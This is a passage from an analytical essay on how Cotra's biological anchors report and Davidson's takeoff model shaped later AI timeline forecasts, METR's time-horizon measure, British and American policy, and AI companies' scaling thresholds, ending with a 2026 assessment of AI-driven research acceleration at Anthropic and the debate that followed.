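Both methods share a very general structure with Cotra's report: they set a threshold, measure the distance to it and divide by the speed of progress. Anyone who extrapolates a trend to a threshold does this, and neither method starts from the brain or from Cotra's distribution of training compute. The adjustment for AI's help with research is closer to Davidson's model, but writers had discussed AI improving AI since the 1960s. A coding error in this adjustment made the second method's median date about nine months earlier.

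The forecast relies heavily on judgement, as Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge. After adjusting for factors that neither method covered, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters who answered the same question gave a combined median of 2033. Even without Cotra's report, the METR trend and the forecasters' own guesses would probably have led to much the same dates.

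The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, made the connection more explicit when it released a new model eight months later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a short history of forecasts based on computing power. The history starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. It then covers Ray Kurzweil, followed by Cotra, who counted better algorithms as extra compute, and Davidson. The group clearly sees itself as continuing this work. By August 2026 it had moved on to a scenario called AI 2040. That month Lifland discussed the older project in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast on which Filan had interviewed Cotra five years earlier. The topics included the growth of time horizons and effective compute.

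### Does METR's time horizon come from Cotra?

*AI 2027* uses METR's measure of "time horizons". The biological anchors report uses a similar term for something different, although Scott Alexander credits Cotra with introducing "time horizons". If METR had taken its measure from the report, *AI 2027* would owe Cotra much more than its method suggests.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran AI models on the same ones. For each model they then fitted a curve:

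*chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. A model therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person time *h*. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months.

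| Idea | What it measures | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's effective horizon length, 2020 | How much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse | Estimating the compute needed for training |
| Ngo's "t-AGI", 2023 | The time limit *t* at which an AI beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks | Describing how general an AI is |
| Kwa and colleagues' time horizon, 2025 | How long people take over tasks that an AI completes half the time | Tracking progress from one model to the next |

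Cotra's horizon describes a training problem, while METR's describes a finished model. A model trained only to predict the next word would have a training horizon of about a second in Cotra's sense, because the right answer is available immediately, but it might still be able to finish an hour-long programming task. That success would count as evidence for the short-horizon anchor in Cotra's framework and as a one-hour horizon in METR's.

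The citations support the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing to describe AI by human working time, and say that Carlsmith and Cotra discussed "similar concepts". They also took from Ngo one of their two reasons for treating a one-month horizon as an important threshold. In a longer survey of earlier work, they describe biological anchors in one sentence and attribute the framework to Carlsmith as well as Cotra, although Carlsmith estimated only the brain's speed. They seem to be acknowledging related work without having built on its details. A footnote in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise compares the measure to Ngo's idea first and mentions Cotra's report as an example of other earlier work.

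Other readers who knew the field divided the credit similarly. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons that the group knows of. It uses her idea to explain that long tasks are hard for AI because developers can give a model billions of words to predict but can't have it start a billion companies. In a footnote, the group says its own definition comes more directly from Ngo. Toby Ord, who had been collecting AI forecasts since at least 2017, called METR's approach "novel and interesting" in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

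There is still an indirect connection, because Ngo had read Cotra's report. One of his five reasons for thinking that the length of a task matters was that training on long tasks takes much more compute, "as modelled in Ajeya Cotra's timelines report". The other four did not depend on her report. For instance, he pointed out that people also struggle to stay coherent over long periods, and that an AI drifts further from its training data the longer it works. Her draft was new when he formulated the idea around 2021, so it may have helped to prompt him, as one influence among several.

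The discussion under Ngo's post contains a closer precursor to *AI 2027*. Ngo guessed that the length of tasks AI could handle would grow tenfold every 18 months. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, partly because skill at shorter tasks would carry over to longer ones and partly because AI would begin to speed up research. Two years later, Lifland and Jurkovic included this possible acceleration in their forecast. AI speeding up research is also the main mechanism in Davidson's takeoff model. Kokotajlo knew that model well, having written most of the explanation of its framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* a few months before the discussion with Ngo.

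### Davidson's model and Epoch AI

Cotra's influence on Davidson is much easier to trace. Davidson used her estimate of the compute required, but replaced her fixed rates of improvement in algorithms and chips with rates that depend on how much people spend on research. In his model, each improvement takes more effort than the last. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Spending rises as AI becomes more useful, so progress speeds up even before AI does any of the research.

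Epoch AI supplied numbers as well as code. Davidson used its estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. He also cited its finding that image-recognition algorithms double in efficiency about every ten months, whereas OpenAI had earlier estimated 16. The website Epoch built let people change these inputs, as Kokotajlo had done with Cotra's spreadsheet.

Epoch AI later built a successor called GATE, which models the whole economy. According to the AI Futures Project's history, GATE and Davidson's model both set the training requirement for AGI by the same method as biological anchors, and both let AI automate research. GATE puts more emphasis on investment. In its simulations, people reinvest more than a fifth of the world's yearly output in AI. Epoch calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knows of, but says it still needs to be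 calibrated with real data before it can make realistic predictions.

In 2025 John Crox also updated Davidson's model directly, replacing its growth rates with newer figures from Epoch and adding estimates of the small share of research tasks that AI could already automate. Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to about 2030. That date is close to the ones from *AI 2027*, but Crox reached it by a different method, which still uses Cotra's way of measuring the distance to AGI.

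Epoch's measurements remain useful for testing parts of the model. In Davidson's fastest takeoffs, which last less than a year, developers scale up quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they had taken all of it, they would have had three to five times as much, or about half an order of magnitude more. That is a noticeable increase, but Davidson's best guess for the whole gap was four orders of magnitude.

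### Forethought and "Situational Awareness"

In the report that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, Davidson discussed how quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence but did not focus on it, because he thought people's expectations about takeoff depended more on the years before human-level AI. He returned to the question at Forethought. In his 2025 papers with Daniel Eth and Tom Houlden, he examined whether AI could keep improving its own software even if nobody built any more chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

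The answer depends mostly on one number, *r*. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the quality of the software doubles *r* times. In a simplified version, with *E* for total effort:

*software quality = Eʳ*

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more or better researchers, so *E* grows at a rate proportional to *Eʳ*. When *r* is above one, each doubling takes less time than the one before (13% less if *r* is 1.2). When *r* is below one, each doubling takes longer. These papers take their mathematics from Davidson's report, whose takeoff model uses the same family of growth equations. They take very little from Cotra's report. They leave out the estimate of how much compute a brain-like AI needs, because they start from the point where AI can already do the research.

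Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024) kept a different part of the reports, effective compute, which is the unit that Davidson used and that the AI Futures Project traces to Cotra. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He added up orders of magnitude of effective compute from larger training runs and better algorithms, then allowed for further gains from giving models tools and more time to reason. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be enough. This replaces the most uncertain part of Cotra's report, the estimate of what a brain would need, with a judgement about GPT-4.

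Aschenbrenner very probably knew Cotra's work, since he was on the Future Fund's team in 2022 when Beckstead's announcement cited it. Her report therefore likely helped shape his vocabulary, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of hers. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* suggested that if AGI takes longer than Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* predicted, Cotra will deserve credit for pushing against such short timelines.

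### Why citation counts miss most of this

Scholarly indexes such as Google Scholar are a poor guide to this family of forecasts. They work best for papers with a fixed title, a publisher and references in a standard format, but Cotra shared her report as a set of online documents and announced it on a forum. Later papers may cite the documents, the forum post (as Kwa and colleagues do) or Karnofsky's summary, and an index can count these as separate works or omit them. Davidson's report is similarly split between a draft, a post, a website and the version that Open Philanthropy published.

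The works that cite the reports cause a larger undercount. Kokotajlo's 2021 post, Ngo's post and the forecasts behind *AI 2027* are all web pages, and links between web pages usually don't count as citations. Ngo's post appears in the list of incoming links under *Draft report on AI timelines*, but a citation index would probably miss it. The METR paper appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so its references are easy to count. Along the path from Cotra to Ngo to Kwa and colleagues to *AI 2027*, an index may record only one link to Cotra, the METR paper's reference to her report. That link is one of the weaker ones, since the paper mentions her report only as related work.

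Forecasters could therefore have used the reports even if the count is low. A high count could consist mostly of passing mentions, because an index counts a passing mention the same as the use of a report's model.

### How much depends on one funder?

Open Philanthropy paid for both reports and then funded Epoch, which did most to extend them. Besides the $188,558 for worldview investigations, Open Philanthropy lists two grants to Epoch for general support, of $1,960,000 and $6,922,565, bringing the total to about $9.1 million. Epoch could choose which projects to spend general support on, so these grants don't show that Open Philanthropy commissioned GATE or wanted Epoch to forecast a particular date. But Epoch might have been much smaller without them, and its data went into Davidson's model, Crox's update and Alexander's later assessment of both reports. If Epoch has misjudged how fast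 algorithms improve, the mistake affects all three.

The other branch of forecasts depends less on Open Philanthropy's research. The Center on Long-Term Risk commissioned Kokotajlo's 2021 work, and Ngo was at OpenAI when he posted the idea that METR credits for its measure. METR's measure is also based on tests of real models, which could have shown slow progress regardless of what any funder believed.

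But some of the same people appear on both branches. Jurkovic co-wrote both the METR paper and the forecast in *AI 2027* that relies on it. Cotra commented on a draft of the METR paper, and Karnofsky and Lifland gave substantial feedback on it. Kokotajlo helped explain Davidson's model and later led *AI 2027*. These people read one another's drafts and know which dates their colleagues expect. Even if they all had different funders, agreement among several of their models on a date around 2030 would be weaker evidence than agreement among forecasters who had never met.

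Without Open Philanthropy, somebody would probably still have compared AI with the brain, as Moravec and Kurzweil had done, and METR would probably still have timed its tasks. Davidson's model would have been less likely to exist, because it took more than a year of paid work, started from Cotra's report and needed a team to build the public version. GATE and Crox's update both followed from that investment.

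## Did governments and AI companies use the reports?

The clearest evidence that governments used the reports comes from Britain. In October 2023, about a week before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published background papers on "frontier AI", its name for the most capable general-purpose models. Officials cited Davidson's takeoff model in one paper and relied on blog posts by Open Philanthropy's staff in another.

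### What British officials cited

The UK's Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts to write *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), which cites Davidson's post as one of three examples of AI forecasts. The paragraph with the citation begins, "Quantitative forecasting is a limited tool." Another example is an essay co-written by Ted Sanders, one of the losing entrants in Open Philanthropy's contest, that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. Davidson's simulation had a median of 2043 for full automation, so the officials can't have been endorsing both. They also listed things that such forecasts can miss, including new laws, public acceptance and what people might achieve by combining several AI systems.

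The officials used surveys and their own interviews to discuss when AGI might arrive. Survey estimates of the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2068, and the experts they interviewed gave answers from 2025 to 2070 to never. Neither this passage nor the one on forecasting cites Cotra. Her median of 2050 is well within the survey range, so including it would have changed little.

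The same office wrote five scenarios for 2030 so that policymakers could test their plans against them. The first is about sudden progress, but it relies on a different mechanism from the takeoff model that the officials had cited. In this scenario, very capable AI appears suddenly in the late 2020s, when most people are unprepared. Open-source developers make the breakthrough by combining several AI systems, while a chip shortage holds back the big companies. In Davidson's fastest takeoffs, a large developer gets far more chips and its AI speeds up research. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the fuller version, says that more than 70 experts contributed and that the office had to produce the work quickly for the summit.

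A second background paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, made more use of Open Philanthropy's ideas. Its discussion of future progress mentions forecasts that use "historic trends in computing costs and growth in AI research inputs", and says they sometimes give more than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. These are the methods of Cotra's report and Davidson's "semi-informative priors" report. The discussion cites neither of the two main reports, and its source for the forecasts is a 2021 blog post in which Karnofsky summarised the arguments and expert opinion. *Frontier AI* presents the forecasts alongside surveys of machine learning researchers that also gave more than a 10% chance by 2035.

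Davidson's argument about AI speeding up AI research contributed more to the paper. Officials warned that this could bring very capable systems sooner than people expected and leave less time to prepare. They cited Davidson's blog post "Continuous doesn't mean slow" and a 2019 report by the researcher Eric Drexler. They also claimed that a leading company's advantage might grow as its own AI accelerated its work. For this they cited Davidson's post again, along with a press story about Anthropic's pitch to investors, in which the company predicted that whoever had the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Since the officials had another source for each point, they could have made both without Davidson.

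British officials also cited an unpublished study by Davidson and two co-authors on cheap ways to improve finished models. Someone had presumably told them about it or shown them a draft. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions for years, was one of eight outside reviewers of the government's paper. The reviewers only commented on drafts, and the government said the paper did not represent their views or government policy. The citations support specific claims, and no known British decision depended on them.

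### From footnote to co-author

After the summit, governments supported a regular scientific review of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had 96 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The contributors acknowledged that they still disagreed on several major and minor questions about what AI could do and how dangerous it was. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists "T. Davidson", almost certainly Tom Davidson, ninth among more than 90 authors. He could have added arguments without citing himself, but in a group that large he is unlikely to have settled the report's conclusions alone.

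Economists who advise governments could also have passed on the reports. The most likely example is Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of AI. British officials cited his work several times in the summit's discussion paper, on disruption in labour markets, the concentration of market power, AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and whose goals AI should serve. None of these citations was for a forecast of when AI would arrive.

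Cotra's report remains a standard reference among people who review forecasting methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 survey of the field, calls it the "most mechanistically rigorous approach" to forecasting AGI. It also describes the main criticism, that the brain may be a poor guide to the computation AI needs. It compares her method with Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which estimates an upper limit on the required compute from how language models improve with scale, without using biology. The two methods give noticeably different dates. An official who reads the survey will learn that Cotra's framework is respectable, but also that it is one of several and that the forecast depends on which is used.

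### Did the compute thresholds in law come from the reports?

The United States and the European Union wrote rules that use training compute, the measure Cotra used to forecast transformative AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

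| Amount | Operations |
|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4, as Epoch AI estimates it | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| US threshold | 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, median | 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's short-horizon anchor, median | 10³² |
| Cotra's evolution anchor, median | 10⁴¹ |

The thresholds are far below the estimates in Cotra's report. The median for even her lowest anchor is a hundred times the American threshold and a thousand times the European one. A lawmaker who used her distribution to set a threshold for transformative AI would have chosen a much higher number. The European threshold is just below the compute used to train GPT-4, the best-known large model when officials were choosing the thresholds, and the American one is just above it. Officials seem to have wanted the European threshold to cover the largest existing models and the American one to cover the next generation.

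Lawmakers also had good reasons, unrelated to forecasting, to use compute. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. Compute was already a common way to describe AI progress. In 2023, when British officials set out what they called the "standard analysis" of progress, they cited Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's 2018 study of training compute at OpenAI, Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper "The AI Triad" and data from Epoch AI. The first two came out before Cotra posted her draft.

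Open Philanthropy may still have contributed through its grants. Buchanan wrote "The AI Triad" at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which the foundation had helped launch. He was the White House's special adviser on AI when the administration issued the executive order. Epoch AI, another grantee, kept the most widely used public records of companies' compute usage. Officials would have had much the same reasons to choose a compute threshold if Open Philanthropy had funded this work but never published a forecast.

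### The people whom Open Philanthropy funded

Politico argued in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy influenced Washington mainly through people. It reported that the foundation was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network was directing attention towards speculative catastrophes, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would help the largest AI companies. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was independent. Horizon replied that its programme brought technical expertise into government and did not promote a policy agenda.

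In December 2023 Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, had helped to shape the executive order, including the reporting requirement. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It said that its funders did not determine its findings. Its president, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had then worked in the Biden White House. In April 2024 Christiano, who had reviewed the British paper, became head of AI safety at the American government's new AI Safety Institute.

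These careers show that people with ties to the foundation took part in decisions about AI, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone used the reports. Many of these people had worked on AI risk for years and had their own views, and Christiano's thinking had influenced Open Philanthropy's research at least as much as it influenced him. A fellow who had read Karnofsky's summary in 2021 might have argued more urgently for the reporting rule, but could also have supported it because of cyberattacks or competition with China. The executive order didn't depend on when advanced AI would arrive. A memo in which an official used a forecast to argue for acting that year instead of later would be better evidence, but neither Politico's critics nor the foundation's defenders produced one.

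The reports could have influenced policy more through advisers than through citations. An adviser who speaks to a senator every week has many chances to persuade them, even if the senator never reads the reports. If the reports helped such advisers decide to work on AI, some of the policy they wrote is an indirect effect of the reports. That effect would be very hard to separate from the effect of the advisers' salaries.

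The most senior official known to have read a related forecast is the American vice-president, JD Vance. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said he had read Kokotajlo's paper, meaning *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, he doubted that it safely could unless China paused too. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who feared a race, had not hoped for that conclusion. *AI 2027* took its dates mostly from METR's measurements of AI agents and its authors' judgement, so Vance's remark is little evidence of Cotra's influence. It does suggest that a forecast written as a story can reach readers whom a 200-page report does not.

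### What the companies borrowed

Staff at AI companies were more likely than officials to have read the reports closely. Rohin Shah summarised Cotra's draft for his newsletter on alignment research in October 2020, within weeks of its release. He is also the first author on Google DeepMind's main paper on AGI safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how the company plans to deal with two dangers, people misusing AI and AI pursuing the wrong goals. To prevent misuse, the company aims to identify a model's dangerous capabilities early and restrict access to them. A company needs such measures whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, although the date affects how much time it has to develop them.

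Researchers who advise the companies also knew the reports. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which reviews methods that AI developers could take from other dangerous industries, cites Cotra's draft, Davidson's takeoff post and his "semi-informative priors" report. Most of these methods, such as mapping how an accident might happen, were developed in fields like aviation and nuclear power decades before the forecasts.

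The companies' safety policies contain the closest match to the takeoff model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each promised extra precautions if AI begins to speed up AI research beyond some level. The highest level in OpenAI's April 2025 policy is AI that can improve itself without people. One sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's policy refers to AI progress that is substantially faster than in the past. Both companies worry about the same feedback loop as Davidson, but neither threshold depends on his estimate of the distance to full automation, or even on his unit of measurement.

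Anthropic's early threshold did use that unit. In October 2024, the company defined "dramatic acceleration" as a one-year rise in effective compute equal to two years of average progress between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this definition. The company put average progress at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about 1,000-fold:

*4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35*

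*35 × 35 = 1,225, or about 1,000*

The first two factors match estimates by Epoch AI. Their product is about twelvefold a year, or 1.07 orders of magnitude. That is almost exactly the historical rate Davidson used in his slides. Doubling it gives about two orders of magnitude a year, the speed he assumed for his fastest takeoff. At that speed, AI would cross his best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude in two years. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration was therefore close to what Davidson would have called a fast takeoff.

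The match could still be a coincidence, because anyone who starts from the same data and doubles it gets the same answer. Anthropic also probably got the concept of effective compute from its own staff rather than from Open Philanthropy. In May 2020, four months before Cotra posted her draft, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated how much "effective training compute" had grown since 2012, in the same study that found a 44-fold gain in image-recognition algorithms. Brown went on to co-found Anthropic, and Hernandez joined it. Cotra used their study, so the influence may have run from them to her.

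Anthropic has since moved away from the unit. The third version of its policy, in 2026, referred to fitting two years of past AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, compares the current pace with both the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much and the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help.

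### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A few months later, the outside evaluator METR tested whether the company had reached this threshold. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

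Epoch AI created an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of it, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

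Most of METR's reasons for the figure of 80% are secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers speed up. The public version therefore relies heavily on the benchmark index.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that early signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers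 involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic was selling shares to the public at the time and had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November it told them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." and not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, it had published its safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

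The policy lets Anthropic act on a forecast because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that caused it is finished. Davidson had given a similar reason for studying takeoff in advance. Anthropic based its 2026 decision on its own forecast, and it has not published which future models it considered or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic should, under the policy, record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems, and test systematically whether models are pursuing the wrong goals. This is closer to a rule linking the speed of takeoff to a decision than anything British or American officials wrote. But Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", so it is too early to know what the company will do differently.

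### Cotra and Davidson on the result

Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see its redacted evidence. A day after the assessment came out, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She then worked out in four steps how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

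1. If growth in effective compute doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she used two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute hasn't sped up, the increase in work has to be the square of the increase in progress, or four to nine times.
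3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brought her estimate to about ten times.
4. She compared this with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The first step uses the central equation of Davidson's 2023 model. With his historical growth rates, 0.6 orders of magnitude a year from spending and chips and 0.4 from algorithms, the answer would be slightly higher than Cotra's. Growth of two orders of magnitude a year would require 1.4 from algorithms, three and a half times the old rate. The third step also resembles his model, in which each improvement takes more effort than the last. Cotra therefore used the reports' methods to interpret METR's finding, but METR had reached it by comparing benchmark scores over time.

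Many forecasters had expected a smaller effect. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with her calculations, had predicted that progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's result, and thought that anyone who was surprised had ignored what the companies had been saying for some time. He also noted that the acceleration was several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

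In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had expected. In the middle case of his 2023 slides, effective compute grew only 30% faster during takeoff than before it. METR's doubling is closer to his fastest case, though the comparison is rough because a benchmark index doesn't measure effective compute directly.

He split the feedback loop into three links and considered what METR's evidence implied about each. The first is how much extra research work a more capable model can do, and he now thought this link was much stronger. The second is how far extra work helps when compute for experiments is limited. He changed his mind only slightly about this link because, although progress had doubled without faster growth in training compute, a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up later. The third is how much a given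 amount of research improves the models, and he thought this link was a bit stronger than before. He concluded that the evidence "could still go either way" on whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

Karthik Tadepalli disputed how much of the acceleration was due to AI at all. In a model that he borrowed from Greenblatt, software progress depends on research work and research compute:

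*software progress ∝ (research work)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵*

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute to test their additional ideas. If research work and compute grew by the same factor, research work would account for 55% of the gain. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which agrees with his conclusion that AI's share is below half. He thinks this strengthens the case for limiting the compute that companies use for research. The American and European thresholds wouldn't limit it, because they depend on the compute used to train a particular model.

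This disagreement resembles one that Davidson had to settle by judgement in 2023, about how much the tasks AI could not do would hold back the rest. Companies now have data that could help resolve the disagreement. METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal estimates of AI's speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, neither of which was available to Cotra in 2020 or to Davidson. Anthropic therefore needs their reports less than an outsider does.

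### Authors who joined the companies

Several people involved in the reports have since worked at AI companies. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's speed for Cotra's report, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. Karnofsky, who had commissioned much of the research, joined Anthropic in January 2025, where his work includes the company's scaling policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had known its founders for years, so he might well have joined even if Open Philanthropy had never published a forecast.

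Karnofsky joined Anthropic three months after it had defined its threshold in effective compute, though he may have advised on the definition from outside. He was at the company when it rewrote the definition in 2026. His years at Open Philanthropy planning for AI to arrive early may have influenced the policy more than either report did, and he could have drawn on that experience without citing anything.

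## Did the reports push people in the right direction?

A persuasive forecast can do harm if its date is wrong. Someone who expects AI in 2050 might save money that would do more good in 2027, or start a long course of training and finish too late to help. Transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, has not arrived, so nobody can yet check her median of 2050 or Davidson's of 2043. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* still thought in late 2025 that about 2045 was a reasonable median for such AI. But researchers have since measured the rates of progress on which both dates depend, and they are much higher than Cotra and Davidson assumed.

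### The number that was wrong

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, according to the Epoch AI figures that Alexander uses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The two forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Their main mistake was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was three times. A smaller mistake was ignoring the growing length of training runs.

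From the largest training run of 2020, at about 10²³ FLOP, to the middle of Cotra's distribution was a gap of 12 orders of magnitude:

*years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)*

| Rates used | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, but with the measured rate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
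| All measured rates | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the date forward by about nine years, and correcting everything else adds only one more.

Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would have put the date in the early 2040s. Cotra's median was later because she also assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then more slowly. Five years of 3.6-fold growth cover 2.8 orders of magnitude. The other 9.2, at 0.4 a year, take another 23 years, until 2048.

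Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, because easy tasks have little room left for improvement. Frontier AI is a hard task, so she should have shortened the halving time instead. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input, and that many would want to change her assumption.

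She also capped the gains from better algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, they could cut the compute required by at most a factor of 1,000 by 2100. At a threefold gain each year, algorithms would reach that limit in a little over six years. If progress on today's models carries over to transformative AI, developers have already made all the improvement she allowed for the rest of the century.

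Cotra also overestimated the price of computing, though this error was smaller. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the corrections she made in 2022. The best chips of 2020 were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, and large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price and got more work out of each chip. Together these made computing nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed, a difference worth about two and a half years at her slower rate.

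That August she moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from about 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she no longer required AI that could do nearly all the work of a scientist. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the rest. None of her main reasons was a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress, so the revised forecast still contained the largest error.

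Her later forecasts have also tended to be too slow. In January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. She guessed that this would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why her guess already looked too conservative.

### The takeoff model's score

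In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox changes the date of full automation in Davidson's model, but only part of the change comes from Epoch's growth rates. Those rates move the date from 2040, which he takes from the original interactive model, to late 2034. The rest comes from his judgement about what AI could already do.

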